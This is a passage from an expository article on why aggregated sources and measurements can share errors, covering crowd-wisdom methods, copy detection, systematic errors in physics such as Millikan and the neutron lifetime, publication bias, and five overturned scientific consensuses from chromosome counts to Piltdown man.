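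Since Philadelphia is not the capital, only 70% vote yes, while the average prediction is about 75%. "No" gets only 30% of the votes, but this is more than the predicted 25% or so, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer. If Philadelphia were the capital, 80% would vote yes against the same prediction of about 75%, and "yes" would win. Unlike a simple poll, the predictions provide an estimate of how people would have answered if the other answer were true.

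The experiments covered state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art auction prices. MIT News reported that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. These are good results for a method that needs no answer key or record of past performance.

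According to McCoy and Prelec, the method provably finds the correct answer if respondents are numerous, reason perfectly from probabilities, and share the same starting beliefs and the same knowledge of how information is spread. Each respondent's information must also be more likely to point to an answer when that answer is true. The proof covers only what the available evidence supports. If everyone believes the same falsehood and expects everyone else to believe it, they predict that it will get 100% of the vote, and it does. No answer gets more votes than predicted, and both the votes and the predictions are the same as they would be if the falsehood were true.

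The "surprisingly popular" method, which selects the answer that more people give than respondents predicted, can favour a misconception. If a false rumour has spread faster than people realise, 60% might believe it while the average person expects 40% to, and the method would select the rumour.

Colluders can exploit this because they control both their votes and their predictions. Suppose 70 of 100 honest people vote yes in the Philadelphia example, and ten colluders also vote yes but predict that nobody will. Now 80 of 110 people, or 73%, vote yes, while the average prediction falls to 68%. Yes is more popular than predicted, so the method picks it, which is wrong. Even five colluders would be just enough. Prelec and others have designed payments that make honest answers the best strategy, but a propagandist's workers do not depend on the inquirer for their pay.

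### Looking for copied mistakes

Teachers who suspect cheating compare the wrong answers, because good students will share the right ones anyway. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) applied this idea to databases and websites that contradict one another. Two independent sources will rarely give the same wrong founding date for a company.

In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that are each right only 20% of the time give the same answer to a question, and that answer has a 1% chance of being true. The example assumes that there are 50 possible wrong answers and that a copier copies 80% of its values. The agreement is then about 49 times as probable if one source copies the other than if they are independent. The same calculation gives a factor of only 1.1 when two sources that are each right 90% of the time agree on an answer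 that is 99% likely to be true.

The method is circular, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) acknowledges. Spotting shared mistakes requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires knowing who is copying. The algorithm therefore starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate, then repeatedly estimates the probability of copying, the truth of each value and the accuracy of each source until the estimates stop changing.

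Detecting copiers by their shared mistakes works when those mistakes stand out against enough independent sources. If most sources repeat the same falsehood, the algorithm may accept it as true in its early rounds. The copiers then appear to share true values, which is weak evidence of copying, and the few dissenters appear inaccurate. A popular misconception can have the same effect without any copying. If the algorithm recognises the misconception as false but mistakes people who hold it independently for copiers, the result is still sensible, because their agreement should count for less either way.

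Yes-or-no claims are harder still, because there is only one way to be wrong. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time and both give the same answer, which we know to be false. The formula gives a factor of about 134 in favour of copying if there are 50 possible wrong answers, but less than 3 if there is only one. Most propaganda is about yes-or-no claims, such as whether an election was rigged.

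*Data Fusion* (2015) lists several assumptions the method also makes about the structure of copying, including that copying between one pair of sources is independent of copying between any other pair. A coordinated campaign violates this assumption because one office decides what all its outlets publish. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for common mistakes does not work when sources copy from a good source. An organiser can exploit this by having outlets reproduce accurate material on almost everything and share only the few falsehoods that matter.

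### Hidden teachers

The Dawid–Skene model breaks down when raters depend on one another. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) extends it by adding a layer of hidden "teachers" between the truth and the raters, which are computer programs called classifiers. Each program is a noisy copy of one teacher, and the teachers make independent errors. If 50 programs follow one teacher, the model treats them as 50 imperfect readings of one opinion.

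To find which programs share a teacher, the method looks at agreement in groups of four. In the original model, the excess of agreement over disagreement between two raters is the product of their edges. If four raters are independent, multiplying the excess for raters 1 and 2 by the excess for raters 3 and 4 gives the product of all four edges. So does multiplying the excess for 1 and 4 by the excess for 2 and 3. If each rater is right 70% of the time, both results are 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.026. If raters 1 and 2 instead repeat the same teacher exactly, they always agree, so their excess is 1 and the first result rises to 0.16 while the second stays the same. Jaffe and colleagues use covariances for this test and score each pair by adding up such mismatches over all groups of four.

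They tried the method on three datasets from a public competition to detect cancer mutations, whose organisers had released the true answers. The first dataset had predictions from 124 programs built by various laboratories. The table gives the percentage of errors, averaged over sites with and without a mutation.

| Dataset | Average program | Majority vote | Model assuming independence | Model with hidden teachers | Best single program |
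|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| S2 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| S3 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Allowing for dependence between programs helped on all three datasets. Giving the independence model each program's true accuracy did not improve its results, so its problem was ignoring that dependence. On S2 the best single program beat every combination, but identifying that program required the correct answers.

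The method distinguishes teachers from one another, so it needs several of them. Jaffe and colleagues' proof that dependent pairs receive high scores holds only when there are more than three groups. In simulations with 20 programs, the method did nearly as well as possible when the one dependent group had up to six members, but the grouping became harder to recover as that group grew towards ten. Jaffe and colleagues also note that the model is not identifiable in general. If there is only one teacher, the data fit equally well whether the truth is taken to be the textbook or that teacher's answers. An error that all the teachers share, perhaps because every laboratory tuned its program on the same faulty reference data, could not be detected from the agreement rates.

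The method could be very effective against a crude campaign, because it would treat a thousand accounts repeating one script as a single source. But a more careful organiser could write several scripts and give each its own random mistakes. She could also have the accounts answer nearly every question honestly. The scores average over all the questions, so lying together on ten out of 10,000 would barely change the accounts' agreement rates.

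## Why do separate instruments and replications err in the same direction?

Instruments can err in the same direction without anyone coordinating them. A tape measure missing ten centimetres causes systematic error, while careless reading causes statistical error. A systematic error becomes shared when several laboratories rely on the same design, reference value or assumption, or adjust their work towards the same expected answer. Journals can also turn independent errors into a shared one by publishing only some results.

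### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose that n laboratories measure the same quantity, each with a random error of standard deviation s and all with the same unknown offset b. They will report s/√n as the uncertainty of their average, but averaging does not reduce the offset, so the average misses the truth by b√n/s times its stated uncertainty.

If the shared offset b is half of each laboratory's random uncertainty s, one laboratory's result looks good, but the average of 100 laboratories is wrong by five times its stated uncertainty. The extra data make a wrong value look more certain. Comparing the laboratories doesn't reveal the offset, because subtracting one result from another cancels it.

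Physicists write the stated uncertainty as σ and measure disagreements in multiples of it. If errors follow a bell curve and σ is right, about 5% of results should miss the true value by more than 2σ, and only one in 1.7 million by more than 5σ.

Researchers look for systematic errors by changing the time, place, instrument or assumptions and checking whether the result shifts. This works only if the change affects the error. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes several errors that went undetected for years. At the LEP particle collider, nobody suspected at first that electric trains were leaking current into the beam pipe and disturbing the magnetic field. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a ring that held radioactive samples slowly slipped over 35 years, which distorted measurements of several nuclear half-lives. A German team that measured Newton's gravitational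 constant in 1996 got a result 50σ from the accepted value and needed eight years to find the wrong assumption behind it.

### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1913 by watching charged oil drops fall through air and rise in an electric field. He could not weigh the drops, so he worked out their size from how fast they fell, which depends on the viscosity of air. The radius he calculated was proportional to the square root of the viscosity. The drag on a moving drop is proportional to viscosity times radius, so the calculated charge was proportional to the viscosity to the power 3/2. A viscosity value 0.4% too low therefore makes the calculated charge of every drop 0.6% too low.

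According to *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), Millikan's estimate of the electron's charge was 159.2 zeptocoulombs (zC) with a standard error of 0.07, and the modern value is 160.2176634 zC. His estimate was about 14.5 standard errors too low. Measuring more drops would have reduced the standard error, making the miss even larger in standard errors.

X-rays revealed the error because physicists could use them to find the electron's charge without relying on the viscosity of air. They measured the wavelength of X-rays with a finely ruled grating, then used those X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal. From the spacing they calculated how many atoms there are in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. They already knew from electrolysis how much charge a mole of electrons carries, so they divided that charge by the number of electrons in a mole. Wadlund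 got 159.24 zC in 1928, Bäcklin 159.88 in 1929 and Bearden 160.31 in 1931. New measurements of the viscosity of air in the 1930s then confirmed that Millikan's figure had been too low.

The physicist Richard Feynman told a more famous version of this story in a 1974 speech. In his account, results after Millikan rose a little at a time. Experimenters who got a number far above Millikan's searched for a mistake, but when their number was closer to his, "they didn't look so hard".

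Feynman's mechanism could produce such a creep. Suppose a constant's accepted value is 9, its true value is 10, and honest measurements scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. If each laboratory repeats its measurement until the result is within 1 of the accepted value, the published results will average about 9.3. If 9.3 then becomes the accepted value, the next round will average about 9.5, and the one after that about 9.6.

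The record supports him only in part. The three X-ray values do rise, and Wadlund's is suspiciously close to Millikan's. But they reached the modern value within four years, while physicists were still refining the new method, and those refinements could have produced the same sequence without bias. We also can't tell from the published values which results experimenters threw away.

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* gives a clearer example. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, although the correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the physicist Barnett got 2.0 and 2.3 in two sets of experiments. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein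 and de Haas corrected the systematic errors that raised their result and left alone those that lowered it.

Millikan's notebooks also show that he left out some drops, a few of them only because their charge was too far from the value he expected, though he wrote that his paper included every drop from 60 consecutive days. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) defends rejecting bad measurements but warns that careless rejection can create artificial consistency. Dropping outliers probably made Millikan's uncertainty too small, but it did not cause the viscosity error. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* suggests that scientists might have reached the right value sooner if Millikan had reported a wider interval. A wider interval might have made them less suspicious of higher results, but no statistical method could have extracted the right viscosity from the drops.

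### How often results miss by more than they should

Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times their stated errors. He added that the calculated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory" did.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later ones and found that scientists had consistently underestimated their errors. One of their measures was the surprise index, the share of new results more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one, which should be about 2%. They found physicists comparably overconfident to people in psychological experiments, where the index ranged from 5% to 50% according to CCSP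 (2008), a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program.

Their graph of speed-of-light measurements shows what a shared error looks like over time. Twice, results clustered around one value for years, then jumped to a new cluster, often many error bars away. Comparisons between the absolute ohm and the ohm kept by the US National Bureau of Standards showed the opposite symptom. Experimenters knew that the ratio should be 1, and their results were so close to 1 that, given their stated uncertainties, the chance of such tight clustering was only 1 in 200.

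Bailey's study is much larger, with about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty. For example, results of 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so they disagree by 2σ. The table gives the percentage of pairs that disagreed by more than each amount.

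| Kind of measurement | More than 1σ | More than 2σ | More than 3σ | More than 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 32 | 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.00006 |
| Medical studies | 47 | 18 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 41 | 16 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Nuclear physics | 38 | 16 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Fundamental constants | 42 | 22 | 14 | 7.8 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58 | 35 | 23 | 12 |

The row for constants covers only seven quantities, and much of the disagreement comes from Newton's gravitational constant, which is hard to measure. But large misses were common in every field, and restricting the data to results since 2000 did not generally remove them.

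In the comparisons in the last row, many laboratories measured the same thing, such as the mass of a standard or the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. They disagreed the most. This may be partly because the quantities were harder to measure, since many came from toxicology and environmental chemistry. But the disagreement also fits Bailey's finding that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. Some of the agreement in physics seems to come from common methods or expectations.

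Bailey's percentages also make measurements look closer to the truth than they are, because an error shared by both measurements in a pair cancels when the two are subtracted. National laboratories that shared their methods and regularly compared results had far fewer extreme disagreements on standards of mass, length and electricity. But Bailey notes that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, and that new methods sometimes reveal biases in a standard method everyone had agreed on.

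### Two lifetimes for the neutron

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after about 15 minutes on average. Physicists measure this lifetime in two main ways. In the bottle method, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many remain after different times. In the beam method, they count the decay products from a passing beam of neutrons.

Each method has a natural direction of error. If some protons escape a beam experiment uncounted, fewer neutrons seem to decay and the lifetime comes out too long. If neutrons disappear from a bottle for some other reason, such as absorption by its walls, the lifetime comes out too short. The results differ in exactly this way:

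| Method | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|
| Beam, counting protons | 888.0 ± 2.0 |
| Bottle | 878.4 ± 0.5 |
| Beam, counting electrons | 877.2 ± 1.7 (statistical), +4.0/−3.6 (systematic) |
| Inferred from helium made in the Big Bang | 873.0 ± 6.3 |

The gap of almost ten seconds between the first two rows is about 4.6σ. If errors followed a bell curve, a gap this large would occur by chance a few times in a million. But in Bailey's data, between 3% and 8% of pairs of nuclear measurements disagree by at least this much. The comparison is rough, because the neutron gap is between averages, but it suggests that an undiscovered systematic error is much more plausible than the bell curve implies.

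*Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) notes that the standard reference value for the neutron lifetime rests on eight bottle results. These may not be eight independent pieces of evidence against the beam result, because bottle experiments may share a way of losing neutrons. A common fault is less likely, though, because some use material walls and others magnetic fields. The beam experiments that count protons are more alike. *Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap* (Caylor, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's apparatus as very similar in design to the one used at the Institut Laue-Langevin in France in 1989, so a flaw in that design could affect both.

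Caylor and colleagues examined one possible flaw in NIST's earlier lifetime measurement. A trapped proton can take an electron from a stray hydrogen molecule and escape as a neutral atom, leaving behind a charged molecule that the detector may register less reliably than a proton. They showed that this happens in the apparatus, but concluded that it was unlikely to have affected the measurement significantly. Unnoticed losses of about 1% of the protons would explain the whole gap.

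*Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2024) used a beam at the J-PARC accelerator in Japan but counted electrons in a gas chamber instead of protons, so losing protons could not bias the result in the same way. Its value agrees with the bottle measurements and is 2.3σ below the average from proton counting. Adding it to the other beam results reduces the gap between the beam and bottle methods only to 4.0σ, because its uncertainty is still large.

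*Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) estimates the neutron lifetime from the amount of helium formed in the early universe, since the lifetime affects how many neutrons were left to form it. The estimate agrees with the bottle measurements and is 2.4σ below the proton-counting average, but it depends on the standard theory of the early universe being right.

Some physicists have proposed that about 1% of neutrons decay into unseen particles, which would shorten the lifetime measured in a bottle without adding to the protons counted in a beam experiment. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) reviews this and other exotic explanations, finds no experimental support for any of them, and considers the puzzle open. The newer evidence favours the bottle value, which points towards an error in proton counting, though nobody has found one.

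### When the filter creates the error

Psychologists often combine all the published studies of an effect in a meta-analysis. Even if errors are independent across studies, the published studies can all err in the same direction because researchers and journals prefer to publish positive results.

Suppose a treatment improves a test score by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams each compare 50 treated people with 50 untreated ones. Their estimates will scatter around 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. If journals publish only statistically significant improvements, which here means estimates above about 0.39, the published estimates will average 0.48, nearly five times the true effect. If the treatment did nothing, they would average 0.47. Readers could hardly tell the two cases apart, even with ten times as many studies. Real journals do publish some negative results, so the distortion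 is usually smaller.

Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, tested how much this matters by matching 15 meta-analyses with large replication projects on the same topics. In these projects, many laboratories ran the same experiment, publicly committed to their methods and analysis before collecting data (preregistration), and reported the results whatever they were. In most of the 15 pairs, the two estimates differed significantly, and the meta-analysis typically gave the larger effect.

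Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) argue in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* that the gap between the two is still unexplained, although selective publication is an obvious candidate. A meta-analysis pools studies with different procedures and participants, whereas the laboratories in a replication project follow one protocol. If that protocol is a poor test of the effect, for example because participants see through it, every laboratory will underestimate it. Replication projects avoid selective publication, but their shared protocol can introduce a different shared error.

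Separate instruments and replications can't correct a flaw in a study design they share. For example, observational studies of hormone therapy were confounded because the women who chose treatment were healthier to begin with.

### Blind analysis

Blind analysis is meant to stop researchers from steering their results towards the answer they expect. They add a secret random number to the data, or multiply part of the data by a secret factor, and remove it only after they have settled every step of the analysis. Until then, they cannot tell whether a correction moves the result closer to the expected answer, so they have no reason to look harder for errors in one direction than in the other.

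Jeng describes a case where blind analysis overturned a discovery. William Fairbank's group measured the charges of small niobium spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge, very close to the multiples of one third that would indicate free quarks. Other groups found no such charges. Fairbank's group then repeated its analysis with a random offset, and after removing the offset got +0.189 and +0.253, which matched neither quarks nor any other major theory. Blinding showed that the agreement with theory had depended on choices made during the analysis, but not what was wrong with the experiment.

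At J-PARC, Fuwa and colleagues applied a random change of up to 10% to the density of the helium-3 gas they used to count neutrons. This could shift the measured lifetime by almost 90 seconds, so they could not tell whether their result was approaching the beam value or the bottle value. Blinding the analysis this way would have protected Barnett from the influence of Einstein and de Haas. Millikan would still have made his error, because he would have used the same wrong viscosity whether or not he could see the result.

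Blinding also cannot remove inconsistencies within an experiment. J-PARC's measurements gave 870.9 seconds under one set of running conditions and 884.8 under another. The results from all four sets disagree by an amount that chance would produce only about once in 800 times, and Fuwa and colleagues have not found the cause.

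## What overturned scientific consensuses that were wrong?

Physicists know that something is wrong with their measurements of the neutron's lifetime because two methods disagree. When all the sources make the same mistake, no disagreement reveals it, and the correction has to come from evidence that does not share the mistake. In five well-known cases from biology, medicine and the study of human origins, the consensus was wrong for different reasons, and scientists needed different kinds of evidence to correct it. Popular accounts tend to overstate how unanimous the old consensus was, or to compress a slow change into one dramatic moment.

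### 48 chromosomes

Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, the threadlike structures that carry the genes. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed there were 48, based on counts made under the microscope. Nineteenth-century counts had ranged from 16 to 38, but in 1912 the Belgian gynaecologist Hans de Winiwarter found 47 in testis cells and 48 in ovary cells. In the early 1920s the American biologist Theophilus Painter also settled on 48. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015), at least 40 studies confirmed the number over the next 33 years.

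Painter's name became attached to the error, but he had stated the number less confidently than later textbooks did. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* (Balderman and Lichtman, 2011) quotes his 1921 report, in which he wrote that the number was probably 46 or 48 and that the clearest cells had shown only 46.

Later counts agreed partly because they all relied on poor images. Chromosomes in the old preparations overlapped and stained very dark, so biologists had to judge where one ended and the next began, and most already expected 48. Several scientists who counted 46 assumed their technique was at fault. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu reported 48 chromosomes in all four of the skin cells he examined and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 spleen cells. Yet one of his photographs, published in a book the following year, shows 46.

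Better ways of preparing cells made the right count possible. Growing human cells in culture gave biologists plenty of dividing cells, and the drug colchicine stopped them partway through division, when the chromosomes are easiest to see. Soaking the cells in a dilute salt solution spread the chromosomes apart, and pressing them under glass flattened them. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, used all these steps on lung cells from four embryos, and shortened the soaking to a minute or two because longer treatment blurred the outlines. Of 265 cells, 261 had 46 chromosomes. They left out cells with lower counts that looked damaged, but this could only have raised the average toward the 48 they had expected.

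The technique alone did not correct the count. Hsu and two other researchers each discovered the salt treatment in 1952, and all three still miscounted. *Counting human chromosomes before 1960* (2021) describes researchers who kept getting 48 until they learned to read the new images. Tjio and Levan mention a team that stopped working on embryonic liver because it could not find "all the 48 human chromosomes". Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* presents the liver researchers as convinced that Painter was wrong, which fits poorly with their reason for stopping.

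Painter and de Winiwarter had studied testes and ovaries, so cells in those organs might have had a different number of chromosomes from lung cells. In November 1956, Charles Ford and John Hamerton ruled this out by counting 23 chromosomes, half of 46, in testis cells that were forming sperm. Hsu corrected his count in 1957, and within a few years hardly anyone disputed the count of 46.

### Stomach ulcers

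Until the 1980s, most doctors thought acid and stress caused peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. The main cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Pathologists had seen curved bacteria in stomach tissue since the 1870s but dismissed them as contaminants, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*.

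Doctors had good reasons to blame acid for ulcers. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce them, and he and a colleague successfully treated patients by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. But less acid would help an ulcer heal whether or not a bacterium had started it, so the operation's success was almost no evidence against a bacterial cause.

The bacterial hypothesis had a poor record. In its best-known version, Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci spreading from infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and his treatment required removing every infected spot, which could not be done safely. During the Second World War, ulcers became common among soldiers, and many doctors took this as a sign that stress caused them.

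In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the usual account, his report led scientists to abandon the bacterial hypothesis. Philosophers of science have often used the episode to illustrate how one influential mistake can mislead a whole field.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by searching English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of 162 papers, 145 contained "acid" or a related term, and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. The search covered one database and one language, but the difference is very large. Researchers had therefore lost interest in bacteria well before Palmer. That lack of interest may also explain why nobody caught Palmer's error, although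 two researchers he cited had already warned about the stain.

The evidence came from re-examining stomach tissue. The pathologist Robin Warren found curved bacteria in samples going back to 1979 and noticed that they accompanied inflammation of the stomach (gastritis). In 1984 he and Barry Marshall proposed that the bacterium caused the inflammation, and Marshall drank a culture of it. He developed gastritis but not an ulcer, as *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* points out in arguing against the bacterial theory. Antibiotics then cured him, so nobody could learn whether an ulcer would have followed.

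Antibiotics provided a better test. According to *Publish or perish*, Marshall had noticed that ulcer patients improved while taking them for other infections. If acid and stress fully explained ulcers, killing bacteria should have made no difference, but antibiotics proved to be an effective treatment. Many doctors were sceptical of Marshall and Warren but came to accept the link between bacteria and ulcers within a few years, so *Publish or perish* overstates the resistance when it claims that "Nobody believed them".

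### Hormones and the heart

Hormone therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause, and by the 1990s doctors were also prescribing it in the hope of preventing heart disease. The evidence came from observational studies, in which researchers compare women who have chosen a treatment with women who have not. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* counts more than 40 such studies.

The studies agreed largely because the women who chose hormones were already healthier. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* calls this healthy-user bias and notes that these women were also more likely to be well off, exercise and see a doctor.

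In one part of the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), which began in 1993, researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to take either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Random assignment made the two groups similar in wealth, exercise and everything else that affects the heart, including things nobody had thought to measure. The researchers stopped this comparison in 2002, after about five years of follow-up, because the harms outweighed the benefits.

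*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives both sets of numbers. A value of 0.70 means that women who took the hormones had 30% less coronary heart disease than women who did not. The 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved the result.

| Evidence | Treatment | Relative risk of coronary heart disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational studies, combined in 1998 | Oestrogen alone | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
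| Observational studies, combined in 1998 | Oestrogen and progestin | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| WHI trial, 2002 | Oestrogen and progestin | 1.29 | 1.02 to 1.63 |

The narrow interval of 0.65 to 0.75 accounts only for random error. The WHI result is weak evidence of harm, since its interval nearly reaches 1, but it is very hard to reconcile with a reduction of a third.

The trial did not prove that hormones were bad for every woman's heart. A separate comparison of oestrogen alone, which ran until 2004, found no significant increase in coronary disease. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, which combined ten randomised trials with 38,908 participants, found no effect on coronary events, though oestrogen alone increased strokes.

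The effect may also depend on when women start treatment. In the WHI's combined-hormone group, the relative risk was 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause and 1.71 for women at least 20 years past it. Most women in the trial had started treatment long after menopause, unlike many in the observational studies. Some researchers therefore think that early treatment is safer, or even protective. This is still a hypothesis, because subgroup results are less certain than those for the whole trial. The trials do refute the belief that hormones protect women's hearts in general.

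HERS, an earlier and smaller randomised trial of women who already had heart disease, had found no net benefit. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* notes that some observational studies also found no protection, and that in one of them, adjusting for socioeconomic status gave results similar to those of the trials. Prescriptions fell sharply only after the WHI published its results.

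### Keeping peanuts from infants

In 1998 the UK Department of Health advised parents with a family history of allergy to keep peanuts from their children until the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. Peanut allergy was becoming more common, and experts feared that early exposure could trigger it, though they had no definitive trial to support this. Doctors who followed the guidelines were passing on the judgement of a few committees.

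Peanut allergy kept increasing, from about 0.4% of American children in 1999 to about 2% in 2010, according to *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*. This does not show that the advice was to blame, because the increase had begun before the advice was given.

A comparison between countries was more informative. Peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as in Israel, although the two groups had similar ancestry. British parents typically kept peanuts from their infants, while Israeli parents often gave theirs Bamba, a puffed corn snack with peanut butter. But Britain and Israel differ in many other ways, so the comparison could suggest that eating peanuts early prevents the allergy, though it could not establish this.

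The Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial, published in 2015, tested it. Researchers recruited 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, which put them at high risk. They assigned each infant at random either to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week or to avoid peanuts until the age of five. *Prevention of Food Allergy* gives the percentages who were allergic at five:

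| Infants | Ate peanuts | Avoided peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| No reaction to a peanut skin test at the start | 1.9% | 13.7% |
| Small reaction to the skin test at the start | 10.6% | 35.3% |

Eating peanuts thus prevented about one allergy for every seven infants. Infants whose skin already reacted slightly also benefited, although the old advice would have seemed especially sensible for them. In a follow-up study, the protection lasted after the children went a year without peanuts. The researchers excluded 76 infants with stronger skin reactions, for whom eating peanuts might have been dangerous, so the trial cannot show what would have happened to them.

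The advice to avoid peanuts was withdrawn before there was enough evidence to recommend eating them early. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* dates the withdrawal of the 1998 advice to 2009, when experts concluded that there was no evidence of benefit, six years before LEAP. American guidelines of 2010 also found too little evidence for delaying allergenic foods. After LEAP, countries quickly began to recommend early peanuts, although *Real-World LEAP Implementation* notes that they disagreed about the right age and whether to test high-risk infants first.

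### Piltdown man

Piltdown man was a deliberate fraud, unlike the other four cases, in which scientists misled themselves. In December 1912 Charles Dawson, a solicitor and amateur collector, and Arthur Smith Woodward of the British Museum announced that they had found an early human ancestor near Piltdown in Sussex, with a humanlike skull and an apelike jaw. According to Scientific American's *Piltdown Man and the Dualist Contention*, the find fit many experts' beliefs that large brains had evolved early and that the important stages of human evolution had taken place in Europe and northern Asia.

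Most anatomists worked from casts because the museum kept the originals locked away. Some doubted from the start that the jaw and skull belonged together and suggested that an ape fossil had been mixed with a more recent human skull. In 1915 Dawson reported similar remains from a second site about three kilometres away. An accidental mixture was unlikely to happen twice, so the second find won over some of the doubters.

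The second find was not independent of the first. A century later, De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues obtained matching DNA from one tooth from each site, and scans linked the jaw to the tooth from the second site (*New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created ‘Piltdown man’*, 2016). They concluded that the forger had very probably used a single orang-utan for both sites. The forger had stained and filled the specimens in similar ways, which points to Dawson, though Dawson may have had help.

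The Piltdown hoax lasted 40 years, but many scientists never believed it, as Hawks stresses in *Scientists doubted the Piltdown hoax from the beginning*. The American anthropologist Aleš Hrdlička still doubted it after others had given in. One of those others, Gregory, changed his mind at about the time prominent colleagues accepted the fossil, and Scientific American suggests the consensus may have influenced him. By the 1930s Piltdown man had become marginal, because newly discovered fossils from China, Indonesia and Africa lacked its combination of an apelike jaw and a humanlike skull.

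Testing the bones settled the matter. Buried bones absorb fluorine from the ground, so bones that have lain in the same place for the same time should contain similar amounts. In 1948, Kenneth Oakley of the British Museum tried the method on two other sets of remains and could tell that one was old and the other was a later burial. His first results for Piltdown were less clear. According to a Clark University chronology of the research, a 1949 article suggested that the skull and jaw came from different individuals, but a 1950 article reported that they were the same age.

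Joseph Weiner, an anthropologist at Oxford, then suspected that somebody had treated the jaw to make it look old. *The solution of the Piltdown problem* (Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark, 1953) reported better fluorine measurements, a test for nitrogen, and signs that someone had filed the teeth and stained the bones. They concluded that the jaw and teeth were "quite modern", but still thought the skull might well date from the last Ice Age. Radiocarbon tests later dated one piece of the skull to about 620 years ago, although De Groote and colleagues warn that contamination makes these dates unreliable.

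The dentist Alvan Marston had long argued that the Piltdown jaw was an ape's and that the canine tooth came from an orang-utan. He was right about both, but he also thought the tooth was an upper canine, and the 2016 measurements show that it was a lower one. His confidence would not have shown which of his claims were correct.

### What the corrections needed

| Case | Why the sources agreed | Decisive evidence | How long the error lasted | How soon most experts accepted the correction |
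|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes | Poor images and a number that everyone expected | A new way of preparing cells: 265 cells from four embryos | 1920s to 1956 | Within a few years |
| Ulcers | A plausible theory with treatments that worked | Bacteria in tissue samples, and antibiotics | At least 1940s to 1980s | Within a few years |
| Hormones | The same bias in many studies | A randomised trial with over 16,000 women | Until 2002 | Prescriptions fell after the trial, but researchers still debate treatment soon after menopause |
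| Peanuts | Doctors following a few committees | A randomised trial with 640 infants | 1998 to 2009 | Guidelines changed soon after 2015 |
| Piltdown | A forgery that matched expectations | Chemical tests and close inspection of the bones | 1912 to 1953, but marginal from the 1930s | Almost at once |

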